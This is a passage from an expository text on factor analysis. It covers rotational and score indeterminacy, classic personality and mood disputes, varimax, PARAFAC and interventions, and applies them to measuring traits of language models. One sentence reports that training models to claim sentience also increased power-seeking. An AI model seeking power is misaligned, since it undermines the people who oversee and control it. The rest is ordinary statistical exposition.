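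Gray relied on experiments with animals. Alcohol, barbiturates and other drugs that reduce anxiety made rats less responsive to signals of punishment but had much less effect on their responses to reward. Damage to the septum and hippocampus had similar effects. Gray concluded that separate brain systems handle threats and rewards, and that people differ in how sensitive each system is. A drug that makes people calmer and more outgoing moves them along one of Gray's axes, anxiety, but along two of Eysenck's.

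Eysenck also expected introverts to condition better in general, while Gray expected this advantage only for punishment and expected extraverts to do better with reward. Experiments on these predictions gave mixed results. In 1980 William Revelle and his colleagues found that caffeine in the morning improved the test performance of impulsive people and impaired that of less impulsive people, but that the pattern reversed in the evening. The reversal was a problem for Eysenck because a fixed difference in arousal does not explain it. But the result did not establish Gray's rotation either, because the impulsivity scale was part of Eysenck's extraversion scale and not Gray's diagonal axis.

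The dispute ended without a clear winner. In 2000 Gray and Neil McNaughton revised Gray's theory to separate fear from anxiety, and his original two axes no longer fitted it well. Eysenck's extraversion and neuroticism survive in the Big Five, but many researchers now explain extraversion partly by sensitivity to reward, which was Gray's mechanism. Drug experiments were a sensible way to try to settle the dispute, because they provide information that the correlations between questionnaire items do not contain. But a drug can act on several systems at once, so the direction in which it moves people need not be a basic trait.

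### Pleasure and arousal, or positive and negative affect

Mood researchers had a similar dispute with a clearer ending. In 1980 James Russell arranged feelings in a circle with axes for pleasure and arousal. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen rotated the axes by 45° and called them positive affect and negative affect. LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams (2024) explain in *There is no happiness in positive affect* that positive affect in this sense runs from sluggish to excited, and negative affect from relaxed to distressed. Happiness lies between excitement and relaxation, on Russell's pleasure axis.

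According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, Watson and Tellegen drew their axes through the densest clusters of items. This choice appeals to simple structure, but the density of a cluster depends on which mood words the researcher includes. When researchers sample broadly from the whole space, the words spread fairly evenly around the circle and form a circumplex, like the four-item example. The loadings then offer little reason to prefer either pair of axes.

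Watson's group also gave a biological reason for their axes. By 1999 they regarded the two dimensions as reflecting two basic systems of activation. In their view, excitement and sluggishness were the presence and absence of activation in one system, and distress and calm were its presence and absence in the other. The group could also point out that positive affect goes with extraversion and social activity, and negative affect with neuroticism and stress. Supporters of Russell's axes could reply that every known language has words for pleasure and displeasure. The predictive evidence does less to decide between the two pairs of axes than it seems to, because either pair, used together in a regression, predicts any outcome equally well.

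Much of the argument turned out to be about names. Watson and Tellegen had said that positive and negative affect were independent, and many readers took this to mean that happiness and sadness were independent. In the circle, excitement and distress are 90° apart and should be uncorrelated, but happiness and sadness are opposites, with an estimated correlation of about −.9 after allowing for measurement error. *In What Sense are Positive and Negative Affect Independent?*, a reply to Watson's group, accepts most of the group's claims, including the strong negative correlation between happiness and unhappiness.

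Watson's group renamed their axes "positive activation" and "negative activation" in 1999. *Structure of self-reported current affect* (Yik, Russell and Barrett, 1999) compared four schemes, including both of these, in two studies and found a very large but imperfect overlap. Researchers now largely treat the choice of axes as a matter of purpose. The misreading of positive affect as all pleasant feeling and negative affect as all unpleasant feeling has outlasted the dispute. LaRowe and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 140 empirical articles from 14 leading journals and found signs of this misreading in more than half of those that adopted the rotated model.

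### The Big Five and HEXACO

The third dispute concerns both the choice of axes and their number. In the early 2000s Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee proposed HEXACO, a six-factor model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Its agreeableness and emotionality differ from the Big Five's agreeableness and neuroticism.

| Characteristic | Usual place in the Big Five | Place in HEXACO |
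|---|---|---|
| Quick temper | High neuroticism | Low agreeableness |
| Sentimentality | High agreeableness | High emotionality |
| Anxiety | High neuroticism | High emotionality |
| Sincerity and modesty | Partly agreeableness | Honesty-humility |

A single angle can't describe the difference between the Big Five and HEXACO, because HEXACO has an extra dimension as well as differently placed axes. A calm but sentimental person might score high on agreeableness in both models. The same hot-tempered but sentimental person might score about average on Big Five agreeableness and low on HEXACO agreeableness.

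Ashton and Lee supported the sixth factor with studies of personality words in several languages. They also gave the new axes an evolutionary interpretation. Emotionality concerns avoiding harm and caring for kin. Honesty-humility and agreeableness both concern cooperation, the first through not exploiting others and the second through tolerating people who are uncooperative. Some experiments with money fit this account. Honesty-humility predicts how much people give when the other player cannot refuse, and HEXACO agreeableness predicts whether people accept an unfair offer. Defenders of the Big Five can point to mental health, where anxiety, low mood and irritability often occur together, so a broad neuroticism factor is convenient.

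Psychologists still use both models. Honesty-humility has gained considerable acceptance because it helps predict cheating and exploitation, but this is mainly evidence for measuring an additional dimension, and weaker evidence on whether temper belongs with anxiety or with intolerance. A researcher who compares "agreeableness" across the two models has to check the items, since the models use the same name for different directions.

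### Tom Swift's boxes

Psychologists don't know the true axes of personality, but they can test factor analysis on objects whose dimensions are known. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst called Tom Swift, who knows no geometry and is given 63 metal boxes. Swift takes 11 measurements of each box, including its volume, weight and surface area. Six of the measurements can be calculated from the other five: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound.

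Swift runs a PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated. He gets three components that explain 90.7% of the variance and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. When he adds nine physical properties, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five components, including "impressiveness" and "cohesiveness", that together explain almost 90%. Armstrong concludes that an analyst without a prior theory has no way to evaluate such results, however much variance they explain.

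Preacher and MacCallum reply that Swift used the method badly. He chose PCA and a poor rule for the number of components, and he assumed uncorrelated factors even though the way Armstrong generated the boxes made their dimensions correlate. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes in a similar way, width and thickness correlated .60. Swift also ignored all loadings below .70, included measurements, such as volume, that are products of the dimensions rather than weighted sums, and had too few measurements related to cost.

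Armstrong's data were unavailable, so the repaired analysis used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had generated by similar methods. A scree plot and parallel analysis both indicated four factors. After direct quartimin rotation, these were clearly thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound. The benefit of correlated axes is clearest for cross-sectional area, which in these boxes is width times length. Its loading on thickness was .34 under varimax with four components, but .00 in the repaired analysis.

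The reply shows that factor analysis can recover the dimensions of a box. But much of the improvement came from keeping four factors instead of three, and Armstrong's own four-component solution had already separated thickness, length and width. The revised analysis still merged density with cost, perhaps because gold was both the densest and the most expensive of the nine metals. The boxes also suited simple structure, since the measurements included length, width and thickness themselves. Psychologists rarely know that their questionnaires contain such pure measures.

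Preacher and MacCallum also analysed the scores of 145 schoolchildren on 24 mental tests. Swift's routine gave five components, whereas common factor analysis with oblique rotation gave four factors: verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability and memory. The correlations between these factors ranged from .25 to .43, and their small loadings were closer to zero than those of the components. The four factors therefore have better simple structure, but this does not establish whether the four abilities are separate causes.

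### Revelle's objection to factors as causes

Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, argues that psychologists too often mistake factors for things that exist and cause behaviour. He calls them "convenient fictions" that organise a table of correlations. In one of his examples, 19 body measurements from the US Air Force yield a general factor of size above several narrower factors, much as 16 ability questions yield a general factor of ability. Yet nobody thinks size causes long arms, since size is just a summary of the measurements of arms, legs and other body parts.

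He also objects that the search for pure factors can make a test less useful. In one dataset, five items about stereotypically feminine activities and five about masculine ones form two almost unrelated scales. These scales correlate .56 and .52 with gender, with the masculine items reverse-scored. The sum of all ten items is more useful, correlating .74 with gender, but it is the worst of the three scales by the usual standards of purity because only about 15% of its variance comes from a general factor.

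This result is an instance of rotation, because the sum of two nearly uncorrelated scales is an axis at about 45° to both, like elaboration in the example of users' trust. The sum's expected correlation with gender is (.56 + .52)/√(2 + 2 × .06) = .74, where .06 is the correlation between the two scales. Simple structure places the axes on the two sets of items, but gender lies along the diagonal between them. For another outcome, one of the original scales might predict best.

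But rotation cannot recover information that the factors leave out. Nine impulsivity items from one of Eysenck's questionnaires correlate only .11 with each other on average, but people's answers to the same item several weeks apart correlate .52, so each item evidently carries stable information of its own. To test whether such information improves prediction, Revelle fitted models to data from 2,000 people and checked them on another 2,000. Five broad personality scales predicted self-rated health with a correlation of .40, compared with .46 for 27 narrower scales and .43 for a selection of 20 single items. For exercise, the correlations were .25, .33 and .33. Rotating the five broad axes would not have closed these gaps, because the rotated axes would contain the same information.

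His evidence is a good reason to prefer narrow scales or single items for prediction. It is weaker evidence against latent causes, because a real cause can predict an outcome less well than a set of measurements that also picks up other influences on that outcome.

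## When can data identify the axes?

The proof that correlations cannot fix the axes applies only to a single table of correlations. Additional information can fix them. The factors' distributions may show where the axes lie, or a researcher may know that certain loadings are zero. Some factors may also grow from one condition to the next while others shrink, or an experimenter may be able to change one factor at a time. Each method requires its own assumption about the factors, and samples of language models are often too small to check that assumption.

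### Maxwell's theorem

Suppose a scatter plot shows the positions of thousands of language models on two independent factors. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. It means that a model's position on one factor gives no information about its position on the other, not even about how extreme that position is. If both factors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same variance, the cloud of points is round. It looks the same from every angle, so the data can't show which way the axes point.

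The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that only normal factors have this property. Independence means that the joint density is a product, f(x)g(y), and a round cloud means that the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Therefore

log f(x) + log g(y) = h(x² + y²)

for some function h. For smooth densities, this is possible only if log f is a straight line in x² and log g a straight line in y², which makes both densities normal curves. Any other independent factors produce a cloud with corners or spikes, and these show where the axes are. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, conclude that statisticians have misread the classical proof. Every rotation fits equally well, but it doesn't follow that data can never reveal the right one.

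Independent component analysis (ICA) applies the theorem. Engineers use it to separate signals when several sensors have each recorded a different mixture of them. It assumes that the observed variables are weighted sums of independent components, at most one of which is normally distributed. Its basic form has no noise term. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a sum of independent variables is generally closer to normal than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least normal. This identifies the components except for their order, sign and scale.

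Kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution is from normal. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, it is the average fourth power. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher for a heavy-tailed one, in which most cases lie near the average and a few lie very far out. If two independent factors both have kurtosis κ (kappa), an axis at an angle α to the first has kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴ α + sin⁴ α)

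When each factor has kurtosis κ = 6, the kurtosis of the scores is 6 along the true axes and 4.5 halfway between them. When κ = 3, it is 3 at every angle, as Maxwell's theorem implies.

### Varimax with heavy-tailed factors

Varimax also works with fourth powers, and Rohe and Zeng use this to justify it statistically. They assume that the respondents are independent draws from one population, the factors are independent of each other, and every factor has a kurtosis above 3. With unlimited data, applying varimax to the principal components then recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs.

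Rohe and Zeng also connect heavy tails to Thurstone's search for zeros. If more than five sixths of a factor's values are exactly zero, its kurtosis must exceed 3, whatever the other values are. (For a factor with mean zero, the kurtosis is at least 1/p, where p is the share of non-zero values.) Thurstone wrote that he never interpreted a factor analysis without first plotting each pair of factors. He looked for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the centre. If the points were spread evenly over a disc, no choice of axes convinced him. Rohe and Zeng read this habit as an informal test for non-normal factors.

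Their main illustration is a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and 102,660 words. Plots of eight principal components show clear streaks at various angles, and varimax rotates these streaks onto the axes. They had already discarded 12 of the first 50 components because a handful of articles dominated them. Outliers produce heavy tails too, so in a small study varimax could align an axis with a single unusual language model.

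Rohe and Zeng's theorem concerns respondents' positions, whereas psychologists normally apply varimax to item loadings. The theorem extends to loadings if they also behave like independent draws from heavy-tailed distributions. But the choice of items can also produce heavy-tailed loadings on almost any axes.

Factors with light tails are a worse problem. If κ is below 3, the formula above gives the lowest kurtosis on the true axes and the highest at 45° to them. Varimax on the respondents' positions would then choose the worst possible rotation of two factors, however large the sample. This could easily happen with language models. If half of them were trained to refuse doubtful requests and half were not, their positions on a refusal factor would form two clusters, with a kurtosis close to 1. An ICA program that looks for departures from normality in either direction would avoid this error.

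### How many models would this take?

Rohe and Zeng's basic theorem assumes unlimited data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, work out how the necessary sample depends on the kurtosis. For k factors, varimax finds the right rotation if the number of respondents n is at least of the order of the larger of

k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² log² n / (κ − 3)

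Both terms grow without limit as κ approaches 3. If κ falls from 6 to 3.3, the first term becomes 100 times as large and the second 10 times. Han and Zhang don't know whether varimax needs that many respondents, but they prove that it fails when n is below the order of k², even if the tails are heavy.

These results leave out constant factors, so they don't give an exact minimum sample size, but they suggest that samples of language models are small for this purpose. Contreras's study has five factors and 25 models, so k² equals the number of models. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst knows the respondents' positions exactly, apart from the rotation.

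Checking the kurtosis is no easier. For normal data, its standard error is roughly √(24/N), which is .98 for 25 models, .69 for 50 and .55 for 80. A factor with a true kurtosis of 4 would be hard to tell from a normal one in any of these samples. A standard error of .1 would require about 2,400 models. Many fine-tuned versions of the same base models could make up that number, but they would not be independent draws.

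It is also doubtful that the factors are independent. A developer that trains its models to be cautious may well also change their tone and verbosity, so these traits would tend to vary together across developers. For most current samples, then, the fact that varimax can recover true axes is not evidence that it has done so.

### Loadings fixed at zero

Confirmatory factor analysis removes this rotational freedom more directly by fixing some loadings at zero. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) reviews two versions of this approach. In the older one, the first item loads only on the first factor, the second item only on the first two, and so on. No rotation preserves this pattern, but the factors then depend on the order of the items.

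The newer version assumes that every factor has at least two anchor items, which load on that factor and no other. The analyst doesn't need to know the anchors in advance and can identify them from the covariances under some further assumptions. But if a factor has no anchors, the method has no basis for placing its axis.

In both versions, the axes are unique because the researcher has assumed something about where they lie. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (Bing, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes an old description of most such conditions as "more or less arbitrary".

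A confirmatory model can still be informative if it fixes more loadings at zero than are needed to determine the axes. Suppose 20 items each load on one of four correlated factors. The researcher has fixed 60 loadings at zero, but 12 would be enough, so the other 48 can be tested against the data. If the model fits well, the factor space contains four directions with this pattern of zeros.

It is a further step to say that these directions are the traits, since the designer's choice of items may have produced the zeros.

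### Cattell's proportional profiles

Raymond Cattell, who developed an early personality questionnaire based on factor analysis, looked for a rule that depended less on the choice of items. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*, quotes Cattell's 1944 remark that finding the same factors in similar samples is "an empty challenge", since such samples differ only by chance. Harshman adds that even a rule for making the loadings as complicated as possible would probably give consistent results.

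Cattell proposed changing the conditions so that some factors become stronger or weaker than others. He argued that if a factor is a real influence, all its loadings should then rise or fall in the same proportion. An arbitrary mixture of two factors would not behave this way. He called this principle parallel proportional profiles.

Two conditions are enough to show how it works. Let Σₖ be the covariance matrix of the items in condition k. If the factors are uncorrelated, and one ignores the variance that is unique to each item,

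Σₖ = ΛDₖΛᵀ

The loadings Λ are the same in both conditions, while the diagonal matrix Dₖ contains the variances of the factors in condition k. Suppose that different loadings ΛM, with factor variances Dₖ*, fit both conditions equally well. As long as no column of Λ is a combination of the others, this requires

MDₖ*Mᵀ = Dₖ for k = 1 and k = 2

Multiplying the second equation by the inverse of the first removes Mᵀ:

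D₂D₁⁻¹ = M(D₂*D₁*⁻¹)M⁻¹

The matrix on the left is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the ratios by which each factor's variance changes. The equation means that the columns of M are eigenvectors of this matrix, which are directions that it stretches without turning. If all the ratios differ, the only such directions are the original axes, so M can reorder, rescale or reverse the factors but not rotate them. If two factors change by the same ratio, every direction in their plane is an eigenvector, so the data do not identify the two axes within it.

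In the four-item example, suppose a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the conversation starts) doubles the models' spread on caution. The variance of caution rises from 1 to 4, while that of helpfulness stays at 1. Elaboration and reserve, which were uncorrelated without the prompt, now correlate .60. Only helpfulness and caution are uncorrelated in both conditions. If the prompt had instead doubled the spread on elaboration, only elaboration and reserve would have been uncorrelated in both.

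The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, so it works for normal factors too, but it does require the correlations between factors to stay the same. Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, explain that the axes can be unique even for correlated factors if the correlations are constant, but not if they can change freely. Someone who believed that the prompt had only made elaboration and reserve correlated could therefore keep those axes.

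Two conditions cannot settle that disagreement, because for any two covariance matrices on the same factor space, some set of axes makes the factors uncorrelated in both. The method therefore gives an answer even if its assumptions are wrong. If the model assumes uncorrelated factors, the data can contradict it only when there are at least three conditions.

The analyst also has to use covariances instead of correlations, because standardising the items separately in each condition would hide the proportional change. In the example, again ignoring unique variance, the standardised loading of "explains at length" on helpfulness would fall from .71 to .45 when caution becomes more variable, even though helpfulness has not changed. The loading of "volunteers help" would stay at 1.

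### PARAFAC and its possible uses

Harshman developed Cattell's principle into a model called PARAFAC, short for parallel factor analysis. It applies to a table with three dimensions, such as language models, items and conditions. The score of model i on item j in condition k is

xᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ fᵢᵣ aⱼᵣ cₖᵣ + remainder

where f is the model's position on factor r, a is the item's loading and c is the strength of the factor in that condition. If the factors have sufficiently distinct patterns in all three dimensions, any rotation makes the fit worse.

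Harshman tried this on the voice frequencies of 11 people pronouncing eight vowels. The analysis gave three factors that resembled dimensions phoneticians had already proposed from tongue position and the sound of the vowels. Chemists also use the model to separate the spectra of mixed substances, and in that case true factors are known to exist.

Harshman recognised that personality is a harder case. The model assumes that a condition multiplies everyone's position on a factor by the same amount. This is plausible for inflation, which affects many businesses at once, but one person's hostility may increase while another's declines. Fitting the model to covariance matrices relaxes this assumption, because only the average strength of each factor has to change in a distinct way.

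In an early experiment on motivation in 1954, Haverland studied two groups of rats, one in which food deprivation varied more and one in which water deprivation varied more. Ordinary simple structure produced recognisable hunger and thirst factors, but Cattell doubted that proportional profiles had given a meaningful solution. Proportional profiles may have failed because the experiment used a version that required uncorrelated factors and started from correlations.

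Researchers can create new conditions for language models much more easily than for people. Varying the system prompt is similar to one of Cattell's suggestions, varying a test's instructions. But the prompt has to change how much the models differ from each other. If it makes all of them more cautious by the same amount, the covariances stay the same and the axes can still be rotated freely.

Researchers could also compare languages, since a factor could be weaker in a language that some models know poorly. But translation may change an item's meaning and hence its loadings, which the method assumes to be constant. A third option is to compare training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Safety training might increase the differences between models in caution, but it might also create a new factor or link two old ones. System prompts seem the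 most promising of the three, because the items and the models stay the same.

### Interventions on one factor

An intervention that changes only one factor gives even more direct evidence. If the factors are uncorrelated and the variance of one of them changes from d₁ to d₂, then

Σ₂ − Σ₁ = (d₂ − d₁)λλᵀ

where λ is that factor's column of loadings. The change in the covariances therefore reveals the whole column, apart from its sign and scale. In the example, the prompt that affected only caution would leave the variance of "volunteers help" unchanged and increase that of the other three items.

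Causal representation learning, a field that combines factor models with the study of cause and effect, extends this idea to factors that influence each other. A perfect intervention cuts one factor off from all its causes and leaves the mechanisms behind the other factors unchanged. According to Moran and Aragam, Squires and coworkers showed in 2023 that when the data are weighted sums of the factors, one perfect intervention on each factor is enough to recover the network of influences between them. They also showed that this is impossible if any factor has had no intervention. Five factors would therefore require at least five interventions.

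Weaker interventions, which change a factor but leave it connected to its causes, provide less information. Without further assumptions, they show which factors affect which others, but not which of those effects are direct.

It is hard to know whether an intervention on a language model has met these conditions. Biologists can switch off a chosen gene, but nobody can do the same to a model's caution factor. When Hunter and colleagues trained for claims of sentience, power-seeking also increased. The training may have changed a single factor behind both behaviours, a factor that influences another, or two unrelated factors at once. Gray's drug experiments had the same weakness. Some methods don't require knowing which variables an intervention changed, but Moran and Aragam note that much less is known about this case when those variables are unobserved.

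They also distinguish identifying a factor from understanding it. A method may recover a unique direction that doesn't match any familiar concept, and researchers would still need other information to interpret it.

### Local optima

Rotation software can miss the true axes even when they give the best value of the rotation criterion. Most programs start from one position and turn the axes step by step until no small turn improves that value. They can therefore stop at a local optimum, which is better than all nearby positions but not the best overall.

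Bing and colleagues point out that Rohe and Zeng's guarantee for varimax holds only for the global optimum, and that they know of no existing varimax algorithm proven to reach that optimum. Their alternative, deflation varimax, finds one axis at a time and does have such guarantees, given suitable starting points. It still assumes independent, heavy-tailed factors.

Nguyen and Waller (2023), in *Local minima and factor rotations in exploratory factor analysis*, measured how often rotation produces local solutions. They simulated 16,000 datasets and ran more than 57 million rotations with varimax, oblimin, an entropy-based rule, and two versions of geomin. All five methods reached local solutions under some conditions, geomin most often. The study also examined local solutions in real answers to 54 personality items.

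When a simulated dataset had several solutions, the one with the best criterion value was typically not the most accurate. The solution with the most near-zero loadings was usually closer to the true loadings. Choosing that solution probably works best when the true factors have many zero loadings, and it may not help with items that form a circumplex.

Hattori, Zhang and Preacher reached a similar conclusion about geomin in *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation* (2017). The best solution in the population may be only a local solution in a sample, so an analyst who keeps only the top result can discard the right axes. They found that 100 random starting positions seemed sufficient to reveal whether there were several solutions. If a study reports only the best result from those 100 runs, readers can't tell whether a quite different set of traits scored almost as well.

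## Does fixing the axes fix each model's score?

Even if a researcher has fixed the rotation, perhaps with anchor items or a well-aimed intervention, and knows every loading exactly, the position of each language model along the axes is still not determined. This problem is called factor score indeterminacy, and it arises even with a single factor, when there is nothing to rotate. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, complains that textbooks tend to omit or blur either this problem or rotational indeterminacy, and points out that solving the rotation problem does not solve the score problem.

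### More unknowns than answers

A factor model with p items and m factors has p + m unobserved variables, because every item has a remainder of its own. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through a case with one factor and four items that load .8, .6, .5 and .4 on it. Four answers from each respondent then have to fix five unknowns. For a single respondent any factor score will do, since the remainders can absorb the difference. As a set, the scores must also meet the factor model's usual assumptions, including a variance of one. Infinitely many sets do, and all of them have the form

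ξ = ξ̂ + u

The first part, ξ̂, is the regression estimate, the weighted sum of the answers that correlates most highly with the factor. The analyst can calculate it exactly, but its variance is below one, so it cannot be the factor by itself. The second part, u, supplies the missing variance and can be any variable uncorrelated with the items, including the output of a random number generator.

Johnson compares a symmetrical u with a heavily skewed one. The symmetrical u spreads the ability behind the test evenly around the average, while the skewed one gives a small group of people an exceptional amount of it. Both reproduce the same answers, with the same loadings and correlations.

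How much room this leaves depends on ρ² (rho squared), the share of the factor's variance that the regression estimate captures. For one factor,

ρ² = s/(1 + s), where s = Σ λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²)

Each term of s is the variance that the factor explains in an item divided by the variance it does not explain. In Johnson's example, s is 2.86 and ρ² is .74, so u has a variance of .26.

The two most different sets of scores add the same u to the estimate in one case and subtract it in the other. Their correlation is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or

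2ρ² − 1

The psychometrician Louis Guttman published this result in 1955. In Johnson's example the minimum is .48. If ρ² is .5, the estimate correlates .71 with the factor, but two equally valid sets of scores can be uncorrelated. If ρ² is below .5, they can be negatively correlated.

| Items, each loading .5 | s | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | .57 | .14 |
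| 10 | 3.3 | .77 | .54 |
| 27 | 9 | .90 | .80 |
| 100 | 33.3 | .97 | .94 |
| 1,000 | 333.3 | .997 | .994 |

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats a determinacy (ρ²) of .5 as the bare minimum and .8 or .9 as a more reasonable standard. Reaching .9 takes 27 items if each loads .5 on the factor, and 91 if each loads .3.

When all the loadings are equal, ρ² equals Cronbach's alpha. *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (2016) shows more generally that ρ² equals the reliability of the regression estimate if the factors are uncorrelated and each item loads on only one of them. An alpha of .77, which many researchers would accept, is therefore compatible with two sets of scores that correlate only .54. The scales that Contreras built have alphas of at least .93, so if each measured a single factor with equal loadings,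 the minimum correlation would be .86 or higher.

Testing more language models does not help, because it only makes the estimated loadings more accurate, and the calculation above already assumes perfect loadings. Asking each question many times, as Contreras did, helps because it removes random variation from the answers and so raises the loadings, but it can't remove what is specific to the question itself.

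Principal components avoid the problem because a component is a weighted sum of the items and has no u. The 50 language models in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues therefore have exact component scores. However, a common cause would leave the remainders uncorrelated with it and with each other, and Johnson explains that no weighted sum of the items can do this.

### Correlations with an outcome

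Score indeterminacy also affects what a researcher can say about a factor's relation to anything outside the questionnaire. Suppose that the regression estimate from ten items loading .5 correlates .5 with how much users trust a language model, and that no other combination of the items predicts trust better. The arbitrary part u has to be uncorrelated with the items, but it may correlate with the part of trust that the items do not predict. The correlation between the factor and trust can then lie anywhere in the range

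.5ρ ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − .25))

which runs from .02 to .85. With a hundred items it narrows to between .34 and .64. Researchers usually get a single figure, .57 for the ten items, by assuming that trust is related to the items only through the factor. That may be a sensible assumption, but the questionnaire does not test it.

The regression estimate is safe to use for prediction, because it is unique and correlates .5 with trust whatever u is. The uncertainty concerns statements about the factor it estimates.

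### From Wilson to Maraun

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904 to measure general intelligence, which he called g. He summed up the work in *The Abilities of Man* in 1927. The mathematician Edwin Wilson reviewed the book the following year and pointed out that many variables could serve equally well as g. Spearman could not follow the argument at first, and Wilson pursued it in letters and papers for more than a decade.

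Peeters reports that in the early 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate part and an arbitrary part, and showed that the arbitrary part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Kestelman extended the analysis to several uncorrelated factors in 1952, and Guttman extended it to correlated factors in 1955.

The subject then went quiet until Peter Schönemann took it up again in 1971, with a paper on the average of Guttman's minimum correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated, the average over all the unobserved variables, remainders included, is

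(p − m)/(p + m)

It depends only on the number of items and factors. With four items and one factor, it is .6 whatever the loadings are, so better items can make the factor more determinate only by making the remainders less determinate. Schönemann and Wang (1972) developed the subject further in *Some new results on factor indeterminacy*, and other papers followed.

In 1981 the statistician David Bartholomew argued that there was no special problem. In his view, psychometricians had treated a respondent's factor score as a fixed unknown number when it was really a random variable. The answers don't determine its value, but they give it a probability distribution, the posterior. For a normally distributed factor, this distribution is centred on ξ̂ and has variance 1 − ρ². Bartholomew's textbook, *Latent Variable Models and Factor Analysis* (2011), gives a formula for the correlation between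 estimate and factor equivalent to the one above, and interprets a high value as a sign that the data locate the factor precisely.

In the earlier example, language model Y led language model X on helpfulness by 1.20 to 1.00. On this reading, if these are regression estimates from ten items loading .5, there is a 38% chance that X is actually more helpful than Y. The chance is 20% with a hundred items and 0.5% with a thousand. A published ranking of language models could report these probabilities beside the scores.

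Michael Maraun rejected Bartholomew's view in 1996, in the lead article of a journal issue devoted to the dispute. He argued that any variable that satisfies the equations of the factor model is a common factor, and that no other test applies, so there is no single hidden variable for the answers to locate. He traced the idea of one true score to picturing the factor as a hidden cause, which is not part of the equations. Critics replied that the same reasoning would invalidate almost all methods of psychological measurement. They preferred to define a factor by a large domain of behaviour that the items sample.

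### Is it ordinary uncertainty?

Peeters (2026) agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should quantify the uncertainty, but denies that this resolves the problem. One reason is that the most probable scores do not satisfy the factor model. With ten items that each load .5, the scores have a variance of .77 instead of 1, and they correlate with the estimated remainders. This is not a strong objection, because best guesses normally vary less than the quantity being estimated.

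Another of Peeters's reasons is stronger. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, data can show that an initial assumption about a distribution was poor. But nobody observes a factor directly, and Peeters holds that no data can distinguish between the distributions one might assume for it. Johnson's symmetrical and skewed versions of the same ability are an example. Peeters's claim is right for the usual factor model, which requires only that the factor and the remainders be uncorrelated. It is too strong if the model requires them to be fully independent, because the shape of the answers' distribution then gives some information about the factor.

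The two sides agree that if u is random and normally distributed, adding it to ξ̂ is the same as drawing a score from Bartholomew's posterior. They disagree about whether one of the possible sets of scores is the true one. A researcher can reasonably treat the spread as uncertainty about caution if they have independent grounds to think that caution is a real property of language models that affects the models' answers. Someone who knows caution only as "factor 2" has no such grounds. Both should report ρ², but few researchers do. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) likewise argues that factor indeterminacy is part of the uncertainty of a psychological measurement, and observes that researchers mostly ignore it.

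### What thousands of items can do

Peeters's main theorem generalises Piaggio's result to any number of factors, correlated or not. Scores approach full determinacy as the number of items grows without limit, but no finite number of items is enough to reach it. The theorem requires the number of factors to stay finite and every factor to keep a fixed share of the items. The items that load on each factor must also stay above some minimum strength.

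The case of one factor shows why. If every item adds at least some fixed positive amount to s, then s grows without limit and ρ² approaches 1. If each item adds less than the one before, ρ² may not approach 1. For example, if the items add 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, s stays below 1.65 and ρ² stays below .63, even with infinitely many items.

Peeters concludes that the factor model may be unsuitable for traditional questionnaires but suits data with hundreds or thousands of variables. Such data are much easier to collect from language models than from people, because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring. The data can also have more items than respondents, since Peeters provides an estimation method for that case.

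Adding items does not settle the rotation. Peeters proves that the scores converge on every set of axes, perpendicular or slanted. With a thousand items loading .5 on helpfulness and another thousand on caution, a researcher could be almost certain that model Y scores higher than model X on helpfulness and lower on elaboration, but still could not tell from the items which of these two dimensions is the trait. Peeters also suggests that when the factor model describes the data adequately, successful scoring justifies believing that what it measures is real. At most, this supports the reality of the factor space, because helpfulness and elaboration become determinate together.

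All this assumes that the added items load on the same factors as the old ones and have unrelated remainders. Paraphrasing is the easiest way to produce thousands of questions, but paraphrases of the same question have related remainders. Suppose a designer writes ten versions of each of ten questions. All hundred items load .5 on the factor, but versions of the same question correlate .60 with each other instead of the .25 that the factor alone would produce. Then ρ² is .87, compared with .97 for a hundred questions with unrelated remainders. More paraphrases of the same ten questions could not raise it above .88.

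Adding questions with new content carries a different risk, because it may change what the factor measures. In Johnson's example, four tasks that require people to rotate objects mentally yield a factor, and the researcher then adds a task about finding one's way through a town. The new factor might still be mental rotation, or it might be a broader spatial ability, and there may be no correct answer. The same problem arises when a designer adds questions about medical advice to a caution scale. Steiger raises this as a general objection to the appeal to infinitely many items, because one cannot say which items belong to the domain without already knowing what the factor is. Until the added items exist, the scores remain as uncertain as the present items leave them. The objection does not contradict Peeters's theorem, but it does mean a researcher has to say in advance what the added questions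 should measure and then check that they load as expected. Peeters likewise warns that factoring an arbitrary collection of items will not produce determinate scores.

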